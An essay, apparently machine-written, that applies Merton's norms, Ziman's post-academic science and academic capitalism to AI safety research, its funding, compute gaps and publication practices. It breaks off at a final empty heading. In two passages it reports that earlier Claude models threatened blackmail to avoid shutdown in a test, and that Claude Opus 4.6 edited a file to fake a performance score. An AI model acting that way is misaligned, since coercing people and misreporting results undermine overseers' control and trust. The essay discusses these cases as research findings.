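# Academic capitalism, post-academic science and the norms of AI safety research

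## Merton's norms and the institutions that do AI safety research

Academic capitalism and post-academic science are two theories about what happens to research when money and management direct it. Sheila Slaughter and Larry Leslie, who studied higher education, used "academic capitalism" for the market or market-like efforts of universities and their staff to secure outside money. The physicist John Ziman used "post-academic science" for a research culture in which academic and industrial practice merge and research is expected to be useful. Both theories describe a drift away from an older way of doing science, which the American sociologist Robert Merton described in a short 1942 essay that became the standard account.

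AI safety research is an awkward case for these ideas because companies that sell AI systems do much of it, often on their own products. Governments and the public have to decide how far to believe the results. Whether this research can follow the norms Merton described depends on what those norms require, who does the research, who funds it and who owns the computers it uses.

### The four norms

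In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) wrote about science under attack. Many of his examples come from Germany, where the National Socialist government had removed scholars from their posts and some physicists were promoting an "Aryan" physics. He took the goal of science to be more certified knowledge, and identified four rules of conduct that scientists treat as binding while they pursue it. He thought scientists follow these rules both because the rules work and because they believe the rules are right.

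Universalism requires scientists to judge every claim by "preestablished impersonal criteria", whoever makes it. A Nuremberg decree, for example, could not invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia devised by a German chemist of Jewish descent. The norm also opens scientific careers to anyone competent to pursue them.

Merton called the next norm "communism", meaning common ownership; openness is a less distracting name. Findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm", he wrote, citing Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. People disapproved of Cavendish's silence even though he gained nothing by it. Merton also saw that openness conflicts with commerce. He cited an 1897 American court ruling that an invention is its inventor's absolute property and that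 the inventor may keep the knowledge of it from the public. Some scientists of his day, however, took out patents to make sure that their work stayed available.

Disinterestedness is the norm that readers most easily misunderstand. Merton saw it as "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", and said there was no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually selfless. A vain or greedy scientist still has reason to report honestly, because fellow experts can check the result and punish a false one. Whether the norm holds in a company therefore depends on the institutional controls on its researchers, and proof that a researcher is sincere or greedy does not settle it.

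Merton thought this control depends on scientists answering mainly to other scientists. Doctors and lawyers have more room to exploit their clients, who cannot judge the work. Where scientists, too, deal chiefly with laypeople, he expected them to have incentives to evade the norms, and to abuse their expert authority once qualified peers could no longer keep them in check. An AI company that presents safety findings to customers and legislators is close to this situation, unless rival experts have access to the same findings.

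The last norm is organized skepticism, the "detached scrutiny of beliefs in terms of empirical and logical criteria". Merton treated it as a rule for both method and institutions. Other institutions resist this scrutiny because it extends to what they hold sacred. By 1942, Merton thought that economic and political groups resisted it more than churches did.

Merton had no survey or written code to go on, so he inferred the norms from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and their "moral indignation" when someone broke the rules. Critics of the norms sometimes miss that, by this reasoning, a norm can be broken often and still exist, as long as people object when it is broken. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a nationalist manifesto, and scientists on both sides of the quarrel that followed accused the enemy's researchers of bias, incompetence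 and dishonesty. The accusers broke the norm of universalism but also affirmed it, because national bias is a disgrace only to people who hold that nationality should not count. Similarly, when researchers complain that a laboratory has announced a result and withheld the method, their complaint is some evidence that openness is still a norm for some people.

The method is weak in that indignation can be a debating tactic, and later sociologists found that scientists also live by counter-norms, such as secrecy, which they defend with equal conviction. Others rearranged the list, most famously Ziman, who summarized the academic norms with the acronym CUDOS and contrasted them with PLACE, his acronym for industrial science. Merton's four norms remain the common reference point, and Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*,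 still count organized skepticism among the practices that underpin the authority of universities.

### What AI safety research is and where it happens

AI safety researchers try to measure, explain and prevent harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities in AI systems. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns inside a trained model correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning. Other teams test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or guide a novice towards a biological weapon. Others train models against deception, and then have to check whether the training removed the deceptive behaviour or only made it harder to detect.

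These kinds of work require different resources. An interpretability researcher needs the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. A tester can learn something by sending questions to a model over the internet, but learns more from a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. Training a model not to deceive requires its weights and enough computing power to retrain it. Access to these resources depends a great deal on the researcher's employer, and there are four main kinds of employer.

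Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety researchers have access to model weights and versions without safeguards, and they get the best pay in the field. But their employer decides what they may publish and how much computing power they get, and it depends in turn on customers, investors or a parent company. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Safety research also competes with paying users for computing power, about half of which reportedly went to running products at OpenAI in 2025.

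Universities depend on grants, which have become harder to win in the United States. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but its new grants fell by about a fifth and the share of proposals it funded dropped from 26% to 19%. Universities also pay less than companies. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, put the average American computer science professor's pay at $113,000 a year and that of AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000. Academics can download models whose developers publish the weights, or they can use a company's service on the company's terms. Researchers at poorer universities often rely on free versions, which, as Chesterman and Loy point out, the provider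 may restrict or withdraw at any time.

Non-profit organizations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, depend on grants from donors and on the access that developers choose to give them. Their researchers have no product to sell, but they need to stay on good terms with developers, because they could test much less without that access.

State institutes, of which Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known, rely on budgets that politicians set and have to compete with company salaries to recruit staff. They can securely handle government secrets about weapons and cyberattacks, which the other institutions cannot. But they too have relied largely on agreements with developers for access to models that are not yet on the market. Though funded differently, universities, non-profits and state institutes therefore all depend on the companies whose claims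 they would like to check, because those companies own the most capable models.

### How far ahead industry is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), industry and academia made five together, academia alone made one, and other bodies made two. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation, so it leaves out university models that attracted little notice. Even so, the shift from universities to companies is clear. Universities produced the largest number of notable models each year until 2014, and in 2023, by Stanford HAI's earlier count, they still made 15 to industry's 51.

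AI research's shift to industry was already well advanced when Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described it in *Science* in 2023. Eastwood's summary of their paper for MIT, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, gives the main figures. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were going into private industry, up from 20% two decades before. Industry's hiring of AI researchers had grown eightfold since 2006, while the number of research faculty stayed roughly flat. Company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and 96% of the largest models in a given year came from companies.

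The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in models. Computing power is usually measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip built for AI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These figures are rough (the plausible range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and cover research, training and customer service together. Stanford HAI's 2024 list of large university purchases has 600 H100s for the University of Texas at Austin, 384 for Harvard and 300 for Princeton. The smallest of the five companies had about a thousand times as much computing power as Texas bought. The dates differ by a year or more and universities own other machines, but these differences are too small to explain a thousandfold gap. Individual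 academics have even less. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical respondent could use about four of these processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more.

Governments once held a much larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as public clusters grew by 1.8 times a year and private ones by 2.7 times. The frontier laboratories hold only part of this private capacity. The five estimates above add up to about 6.1 million H100s, roughly 36% of the AI Index's world total of 17.1 million, and much of the rest belongs to large cloud companies. This limits the laboratories' dominance, but universities still have to rent from the same cloud companies.

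The gap does not shut academics out of AI research altogether. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies 11.5%. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of accepted papers on large general-purpose models, found that the median paper used four processors, about what the typical academic has. Some highly cited papers came from institutions with little computing power. Industry's advantage also goes beyond hardware. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of AI use in science, found a link between industry co-authors and work that extends AI models, even after accounting for funding and computing power. The study's explanation is partly that people bring engineering know-how with them, and partly that industry researchers may choose such projects in the first place.

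Researchers with little computing power are shut out of only some work, but that work is important for safety. Someone with four processors can invent a new way to read a model's internals and try it on a small model. But they cannot train a frontier model, and they need help from a company that has one to find out whether the method works on it.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

Stated as ideals, the norms invite sermons. Three of them become more useful as questions about what researchers and their employers actually do.

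Openness means that researchers release their findings and methods. Much of the evidence on whether they do can be counted, including papers, code, model weights, and the detail in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and risks. Methods matter as well as findings because other scientists can't build on a result or find fault with it if they don't know how it was produced. Openness also includes releasing unwelcome results, which is harder to track because outsiders rarely know what a laboratory found and kept to itself.

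*Do funding and pay affect which questions researchers ask and what they find?* This question concerns disinterestedness, which Merton meant as a norm of institutions, so one can investigate it without knowing researchers' motives. One can compare the topics and conclusions of company-funded work with those of other work, or check whether researchers who report bad news keep their jobs. The two halves of the question can have different answers, since a company might leave every result alone and still shape a field by paying for research on some questions and never on others.

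Organized skepticism needs people who have no stake in a claim, are able to test it, and are free to say that it failed. The ability to test depends partly on material resources. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, so researchers can have academic freedom formally but lack the means to use it. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model for comparison, which takes resources. A professor with tenure and no company money is freer to report a failure than a non-profit that hopes for access to the next model, and the non-profit is freer than the company's own staff.

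Universalism is less central to the dispute over commercial AI research than Merton's other three norms, but it is still relevant. It requires careers to be open to talent, and they are not fully open if a researcher's university determines whether she can get the computing power she needs. Critics of industry can also violate universalism if they reject a safety result merely because a company produced it, since they are then judging the claim by its source. A company's result deserves the same hearing as any other, provided that the company has released enough for someone to judge it.

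## Post-academic science: Ziman's account applied to AI laboratories

Merton described scientists who answer mainly to other scientists. Half a century later, Ziman asked what happens to the norms when scientists also answer to managers and funders. He had seen this change in his own department. *An insider's view on science and society* (Vara, 2006) retells his comparison of three men who ran physics at the University of Bristol from the same office. In 1954 Nevill Mott had the independence of an eighteenth-century nobleman, and his contributions to knowledge more than justified it. Ziman took over the office in 1975, with much the same freedom. Twenty years later John Enderby worked there like a middle manager in a firm, reporting to the university's chief executive and competing with other professors for grants.

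### Two cultures, CUDOS and PLACE

In *Why must scientists become more ethically sensitive than they used to be?*, Ziman (1998) divided the science of his youth into two cultures. Academic scientists held personal posts that they had earned by publishing. They chose their own problems, and their one strong constraint was that other specialists would examine their results. Industrial scientists, among whom he counted those in government research and development laboratories, used the same body of knowledge but did not "own" their research, because in general they could not choose their projects or publish entirely on their own initiative. Ziman admitted that the division was highly schematic.

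CUDOS, Ziman's acronym for the norms of academic science, stands for communalism (Merton's openness), universalism, disinterestedness, originality and skepticism. Merton's 1942 essay has no separate norm of originality, the demand that a contribution be new. Like Merton, Ziman did not believe that scientists are selfless. In *Snowballing, but still very much in control*, a review of Ziman's main book, *Real Science*, the physicist Anderson (2000) explains that, in Ziman's account, the profession gives publication, tenure and honours to people who produce original and reliable results, so ambitious scientists have reason to follow the norms.

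Ziman thought the norms also affect the quality of scientific knowledge. *New modes of knowledge production*, a chapter of *Real Science* (Ziman, 2000), pairs each norm with a rule about evidence. For example, it pairs openness with reliance on observations that others can replicate, and skepticism with the rule that a conjecture needs full testing before scientists accept it as established. On this view, a laboratory that withholds its methods also makes its findings weaker as science.

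Industrial science breaks almost all the academic norms, and Ziman summarized its own characteristics with the acronym PLACE. The name plays on CUDOS, the acronym for the academic norms, because academic scientists are rewarded with kudos and industrial scientists with a place. *Post-Academic Science*, a post on the blog Ratio Juris that reproduces long passages of *Real Science*, gives his definitions. Industrial knowledge is proprietary, so its owner need not make it public. Research addresses local, technical problems rather than aiming at general understanding. The organization is authoritarian, with researchers acting under managers rather than as individuals. The work is commissioned for a practical goal, and employers value scientists more as expert problem-solvers than for their personal creativity.

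### Why the cultures merged

Ziman attributed post-academic science first to a limit on funding, since science had grown for so long that national budgets could no longer support its expansion. Nowotny, a sociologist who debated the subject with him, traces his view in *Real science is excellent science* (2006) to Britain, where government cuts that began in the hard times of the 1970s became permanent. Equipment also became more expensive, so scientists had to share it, and they increasingly worked in teams, often across several institutions. Ziman, quoted by Vara, described the scientist with powerful new instruments as a slave to the machines and to the colleagues who help to use them.

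Ziman saw a "norm of utility" entering every part of research, as funders wanted something useful in return for their money. They asked non-specialist "users" to help judge proposals, and people assessed what a discovery might earn before other scientists had confirmed it. Project grants made this demand routine because applicants had to predict their results, and the economic and social effects, before doing the work. Researchers who lived from grant to grant came to treat winning the next one as an end in itself, and their groups turned into small businesses. More management, reporting and evaluation followed. Anderson, who recognized the picture from his own field, thought the absence of autonomy summed up the change better than any term Ziman had used.

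By 1995 Ziman was calling the result post-academic science. In a lecture to the Royal Society, reported that year by Times Higher Education, he argued that funding bodies had taken over the choice of research problems from individuals, and even from teams. He then used the term as the title of *Post-Academic Science* (Ziman, 1996). Other scholars were describing a similar change as "Mode 2", and were more hopeful about it.

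Most of Ziman's account fits AI. Frontier models need enormous clusters of chips and large teams, and their makers expect products. But the limits to growth he described affect American universities, where grants are becoming harder to win, and not frontier laboratories, which use private clusters that have kept growing. Ziman expected universities to become more like firms, whereas many AI researchers moved to firms and kept academic habits such as writing and signing papers. The hybrid he described may therefore be easiest to find inside a company.

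### Nothing but the truth

Ziman's most useful claim for AI safety, made in *Real Science*, is that the public can usually trust post-academic scientists to tell "nothing but the truth" on matters they know about, but that these scientists have no obligation to tell "the whole truth". Their employers, clients or patrons often prevent them from revealing a discovery, or voicing a doubt, that would greatly change how people understood their statements, so everything they say may be accurate and still mislead. Ziman thought people had become so used to this that they had forgotten how much it harms scientists' credibility.

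In one of Anthropic's safety tests, for example, a model manages email for a company and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found signs inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had recognized the scenario as fake, and that it threatened blackmail some of the time when they suppressed those signs. Anthropic published both results. If it had published only the first, it would have said nothing false, but outsiders could not have run the second experiment because they do not have the model's weights.

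In *The continuing need for disinterested research*, Ziman (2002) argued that scientific knowledge must be separate from material interests for people to trust it. He blamed dependence on both state and commercial money, and saw the growing concern about conflicts of interest as a symptom of a deeper problem.

Ziman set out the reasoning more fully in *Ciencia y sociedad civil*, a lecture he gave in Salamanca the same year. Democracies settle many technical disputes by calling in experts as court witnesses, official advisers or media guests. Nobody expects these experts to be perfectly impartial, but they can end an argument only if people believe they are relatively disinterested. Charities and campaign groups badly need such experts because they have tiny resources compared with the states and companies they deal with. Ziman argued that research serving a sponsor's purposes cannot meet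 this need because it is private and partisan, and no activity can be both public and private, or both disinterested and partisan. *Reclaiming academia from post-academia* (Moriarty, 2008), a physicist's defence of the same position, quotes him as calling the two kinds of research "ethically incompatible", even though post-academic science often expects one person to do both.

The appeal to logic is too strong, because a company can publish one result and keep another secret, and a scientist can take up a question for commercial reasons and then answer it honestly in public. The point about experts is harder to answer. If most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them, or need those companies' permission to study them, a court or parliament that wants a relatively disinterested witness will have few people to call.

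### Ziman's mixed feelings

Ziman did not, however, think post-academic science false. Near the end of *Real Science*, in a passage that Vara quotes, he wrote that its practitioners still test theories by experiment and are still wary of one another's claims, so the public has "just as good grounds as we ever did" for believing or doubting them. In another passage of the book, noted by Anderson, he wrote that the direct effects of social interests on knowledge are so weak and self-cancelling that they "mostly get lost in the noise". He was gloomier in Salamanca, but still said that science was freer of systematic corruption than most other professions. He worried that the unwritten rules that had protected it were disappearing.

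Ziman also saw gains in the merger of academic and industrial science. In the Royal Society lecture he allowed that funders might choose "better" and more "relevant" work than scientists would choose for themselves. He also thought the merger might make scientists more responsible. Academic scientists had treated the consequences of their work as outside science, while industrial scientists had left them to their employers, and a person who belongs to both cultures can't comfortably use either excuse. But he expected science to lose the occasional wild conjecture that turns out to be revolutionary. *John Ziman and post-academic science* (Reis and Videira, 2013) identifies this weaker capacity to draw "new maps" of the world as the main long-run danger in his account. Ziman called a return to purely academic science a fantasy, and said in Salamanca that he frankly didn't know what could be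 done.

The phrase "just as good grounds" is hard to reconcile with the 2002 argument. Perhaps Ziman went on trusting what scientists say but grew more worried about what they leave out. His remark about interests cancelling out is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because interests cancel only when they are opposed. Rival laboratories have reason to expose one another's failures, but all of them would rather hear that models like theirs are safe to sell, and competition won't remove that shared bias.

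### One paper and the five letters of PLACE

Ziman argued mainly from his own experience as a scientist and administrator. In *Real Science*, a 2003 review of his book, Aberdein suggests that sociologists and historians may feel the lack of actual case studies. A good case study is the research behind the blackmail result, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026).

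The paper takes its central idea from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", a small shared channel that many otherwise separate processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in language models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the model's internal state would alter the words it produces, now or later, and averages these estimates over a thousand sample texts. At any moment, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever produces them.

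The researchers then edited the patterns they had found. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens before the model answered 8. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer to 6. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero.

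This work is partly proprietary, because Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on that model without its help. But Anthropic has released code for the method and helped set up a demonstration on models whose weights anyone can download, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Outsiders can therefore test whether the lens works and whether other models have a workspace, but they have to rely on Anthropic's report of what it found in Claude.

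"Local" fits less well, because how language models reason is a general question, and the answer might interest a neuroscientist who has never used Claude. The company also has uses for the answer. One of the examples comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, in which the model edited a file to fake a better performance score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures.

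Outsiders can't easily tell whether the research was "authoritarian". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Liang, 2026), a set of slides summarizing the paper, lists sixteen authors, all at Anthropic, and marks the core contributors. Individuals therefore get public credit, as academics do. But readers can't tell from this list who chose the project, who had to approve the paper, or whether the approvers asked for anything to be removed. The paper appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, so it did not need an independent editor's approval.

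In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic explains that it invited outside experts to give independent perspectives on the paper. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* several rounds of exchanges with one of the paper's authors while the paper was still changing, partly because of their questions. Journal referees do much the same. But Anthropic picked these critics, Dehaene and Naccache were judging an extension of the workspace theory they had helped develop, and none of the invited experts had the power to reject the paper.

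It is also hard to say whether anyone commissioned the work. The paper begins with the difference between conscious and unconscious thought and ends with a new way to train models. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and found that it then behaved better even when nobody interrupted. That result supports their theory, and a company can also use it to improve a model. Ziman would have expected this combination, since he thought scientists now have to promise a use even for basic research.

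The last letter of PLACE, for "expert", fits worst. Using a theory of human consciousness to search for structure in a language model takes originality, the "O" in CUDOS, as well as the expertise for which Anthropic no doubt hires people. It also resembles the wild conjectures that Ziman feared funders would stop supporting. The paper shows that a rich company sometimes pays for such work, though one paper proves little about a whole industry.

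The paper mixes the two cultures, as Ziman's theory predicts, but almost any mixture would have fitted that prediction. PLACE is more useful as a checklist. We can use it to identify two weaknesses here: outsiders can't examine the main model, and no independent editor could turn the paper down. A published paper is also a favourable example, because research that fits all five letters may never leave the company, so outsiders can't write about it.

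### Did AI have an academic age to lose?

Ziman's story of decline assumes that science was once more academic. Moriarty mentions critics who dismiss the academic ideal as part of a lost or mythical "golden age", and they have a good case in AI. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, began funding computing research on a large scale in 1962. It soon became the main sponsor of AI at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. In 1963 it gave MIT about $2 million for a computing project that included the university's AI group.

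Ziman's own categories support the critics. He classed government research and development laboratories with industrial science, and in 2002 he named both state and commercial funding as threats. If a material interest behind the money is enough to make research untrustworthy, then research at the main American centres of AI was untrustworthy almost from the start.

The best reply is that paying for research is different from owning its results. ARPA paid, but the researchers worked for universities and published under their own names. In 1966, for instance, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published an account of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He acknowledged ARPA's support and printed the program's script so readers could build their own version. Ten years later he published a book that attacked his own field, including its work for the military, and remained a professor at MIT.

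This reply is consistent with Ziman's definition of academic science. In the Salamanca lecture he said that he meant the terms on which scientists work, wherever they work. Under those terms, scientists hold their posts without having to deliver a particular result, tenure protects their choice of research, they publish, and others criticize them openly. Senior AI researchers at the universities that ARPA funded worked under most of these terms, but they lacked another item on his list, money from a body at arm's length from government.

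When the Pentagon funded academic research through ARPA, a university employed the researchers and a journal decided what to publish. For the global workspace paper, Anthropic employed the researchers, owned the main model and controlled the website where the paper appeared. That isn't necessarily sinister, and the paper may well be right, but someone who displeases a frontier laboratory from within has much less protection than a tenured professor who displeased ARPA. The professor could lose a grant but keep the job, and could still publish in a journal that ARPA did not control.

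Still, researchers funded by ARPA were freer to publish their results than to choose their questions. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and the agency came under pressure to show military uses for its AI projects. The goals of its 1983 Strategic Computing programme included a driverless army vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. ARPA also concentrated its money in a few favoured universities, which was hard to reconcile with universalism. Academic AI researchers of this period therefore followed the norm of openness much more closely than that of disinterestedness. Frontier laboratories can also set the questions, but they own the results too and can decide which ones to publish.

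## Academic capitalism: universities that compete for AI money, staff and computing power

Ziman wrote mainly about scientists, while Slaughter and Leslie wrote about the universities that employ them and paid closer attention to where the money came from. Their book *Academic Capitalism* (1997) covers public research universities in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States between 1970 and 1995. In all four countries, governments were steering research away from what scientists were curious about and towards commercial use.

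Slaughter and Leslie define academic capitalism as market or market-like efforts to secure outside money. A university's efforts are market efforts when it sells something, for instance by licensing a patent or taking shares in a firm that one of its professors has founded. They are market-like when it competes for money without selling a product, as when it applies for grants, seeks donations or bids to become a company's research partner.

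By this definition, a professor who applies to the National Science Foundation is as much an academic capitalist as one who sells a start-up to Google. The term is therefore a poor warning sign, because a public grant usually leaves the scientist free to publish. Slaughter and Taylor (2016), in *Higher Education, Stratification, and Workforce Development*, defend the broad definition by arguing that contests for public money are "quasi-markets" that get universities used to competing. They add that universities compete for prestige as well as income. For example, universities seem to prefer research grants to tuition fees, even though research is likely to raise their costs faster. A partnership with a famous AI company could also appeal to a university for its prestige, even if the university made no money from it.

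### How replacement money brings influence

Slaughter and Leslie took their explanation from resource dependence, a theory that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978. It holds that an organization pays attention to whoever supplies the resources it needs to survive. Contento (1998), reviewing the book, describes how this worked in universities. When governments cut the block grant, which a university could spend as it liked, universities looked for money elsewhere. So did their staff, who wanted to keep their research going and protect their standing. The new money came with conditions, which gave the people who set them a say in what the university did.

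At two Australian universities that Slaughter and Leslie examined, entrepreneurial work brought in nearly 12% of total income. They concluded that a relatively small proportion of money was enough to change how academics behaved. This is probably because salaries and teaching use up most of a university's budget, so a researcher who wants a new machine or another assistant depends on the small part still open to competition.

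The academics told Slaughter and Leslie that the market was a way of getting their discoveries to society, and that profit did not conflict with public service. But universities that succeeded in raising their own money could become more dependent on it, since their success gave governments a reason to cut their grants again. Although Slaughter and Leslie make a claim about the global economy, much of their evidence comes from interviews at Australian universities, as Mazzolini points out in a critical review.

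The theory still fits AI well, partly because it applies to any resource, not only money. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that an organization becomes more dependent on a supplier when it cannot do without the resource, when the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and when there are few other suppliers. The National Science Foundation is an important supplier, but outside scientists review the proposals and the criteria are public. A company that gives away computing credits can choose any recipients it likes and stop at any time. A dollar of credits may therefore bring the company more influence than a dollar of grant money brings the government.

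### Who has a claim on knowledge

In *Academic Capitalism and the New Economy* (2004), Slaughter and Gary Rhoades, a sociologist of higher education, described two "regimes", or sets of rules about who has a claim on knowledge. Under the public-good regime, which they associated with Merton's norms, citizens have a claim on what universities discover. Under the academic capitalist regime, the claims of the university, the inventor and sometimes a company come before the public's. Barber (2006) stresses in her review that Slaughter and Rhoades did not think the new regime had replaced the old one. The two overlap, so the same professor may publish one result and patent another.

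They also did not think that companies had imposed the change on unwilling universities. Rhoades, in *Democracy and Capitalism, Academic Style*, describes academic capitalism as a culture that professors have absorbed. Many think of themselves as small businessmen with a secure salary. Those in well-funded fields talk of "subsidizing" colleagues in other departments, and forget both the public money that built their laboratories and the tuition fees those departments bring in. When professors and administrators bargain over patent income, they argue about their own shares and usually leave the public out.

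The same outlook appears in current advice about AI. BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026) recommends that universities build a cycle in which good research attracts talented people, those people need computing power, computing power makes corporate partnerships possible, and the partnerships pay for the next round of research. This strategy is close to the behaviour that Slaughter and Leslie described, although a consulting firm's advice is not evidence of what universities do.

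Cecilia Rikap, who studies the political economy of corporate power, makes a stronger claim in an essay for Marxist Sociology that builds on a 2020 article she wrote with Hugo Harari-Kermadec. She argues that the most powerful companies are "intellectual monopolies", which keep knowledge secret or charge for it while using it freely themselves. Most universities have adapted by concentrating on teaching and supplying trained workers. Many research universities join networks that the monopolies control, where they have little say over research priorities and earn little from the results. A few, such as Harvard, have become monopolies themselves, able to keep the profits from their research regardless of who sponsored it.

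Rikap's subordinate university is easy to recognize in AI, where a department may build its research on a company's model and have no say in how that model develops. Her third group is harder to find. Harvard is rich, but it has far too little computing power to rival the frontier laboratories, so even the richest universities look subordinate in this field. Her evidence on Harvard is also thin. She argues that its governing board sets research priorities and includes people from Google and Snap, but a board seat gives little control over what a tenured professor studies.

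### What companies pay, and who leaves

Universities compete for AI researchers as well as for money. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published papers with confidential American employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Earlier studies had mostly relied on surveys or tracked researchers through their publications, so they lost track of people who left a university and stopped publishing.

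The pay gap grew most at the top. The threshold for the best-paid 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two thresholds grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million, excluding unexercised stock options. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, though probably partly because doctoral students and part-time teachers made up a growing share of the data.

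As the gap widened, the share of researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. After 2017, the share of researchers under 40 moving to large, long-established firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other firms did not increase. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It works best with the data and computing power that large firms have.

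Akcigit and colleagues also compared the later research of people who moved to industry with that of people who moved between universities, since both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Their patents rose more than sixfold, but from a low base, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The two groups' records had followed similar paths before the move, which makes the comparison fairer. However, people who accept company jobs may already have decided to publish less, so the job may not explain the whole drop.

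The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" in this study means every employer that is not a college or university, including hospitals and non-profit evaluators, so these figures don't measure how many researchers worked for AI companies. The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI researchers even more valuable.

Among AI researchers who stayed in academia, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while the rate among scientists in general did not change. The share of these AI researchers' earnings that came from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. These figures are underestimates, because the records miss most consulting. Even so, they suggest that the typical AI academic still lived on a university salary.

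Barber thinks that Slaughter and Rhoades overlooked a benefit of outside income, which is that professors who can profit from their research have a reason to stay in universities and train students. The American figures don't show whether more professors would have left without this income, because second jobs and departures increased together. But they suggest that the income was not enough to stop professors from leaving.

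### Joint posts, start-ups and gifts

A professor can also belong to a university and a company at once. Akcigit and colleagues mention Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud, and Yann LeCun, who stepped back from full-time work at New York University to direct AI research at what is now Meta. Others have sold companies that grew out of their university work. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google and joined the firm with two of his graduate students.

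Joint posts let professors keep teaching while they use a company's computers and data. They may be getting rarer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found that professors disagreed. Some saw no change, while one at New York University attributed a decline to competition for talent. A decline would be bad for universities, but it would also reduce conflicts of interest. A professor with a joint post supervises students, advises on appointments and reviews other people's papers, while a company with an interest in all three pays part of the salary.

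Companies also fund academics they do not employ. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied this funding in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), whose title alludes to the tobacco industry's "Project Whitecoat". They compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's support for medical research after the 1950s, when cigarette makers paid scientists partly to improve the industry's image and find sympathetic experts. They also looked up the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received some support from large technology companies.

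That result shows how common the gifts were, and the tobacco comparison suggests what to look for, but neither shows that technology companies have behaved as tobacco companies did. Historians know what the tobacco industry intended because lawsuits forced it to release its internal documents, and no comparable record exists for most AI funding. Obvious abuses may also be the wrong thing to look for. *From matters of integrity to cultural transformation*, an essay on higher education under neoliberalism, argues that flagrant cases are relatively rare and distract attention from slower changes in academic culture. Finding out whether company money affects what researchers study or conclude would require comparing funded and unfunded work.

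### Agreements with frontier laboratories

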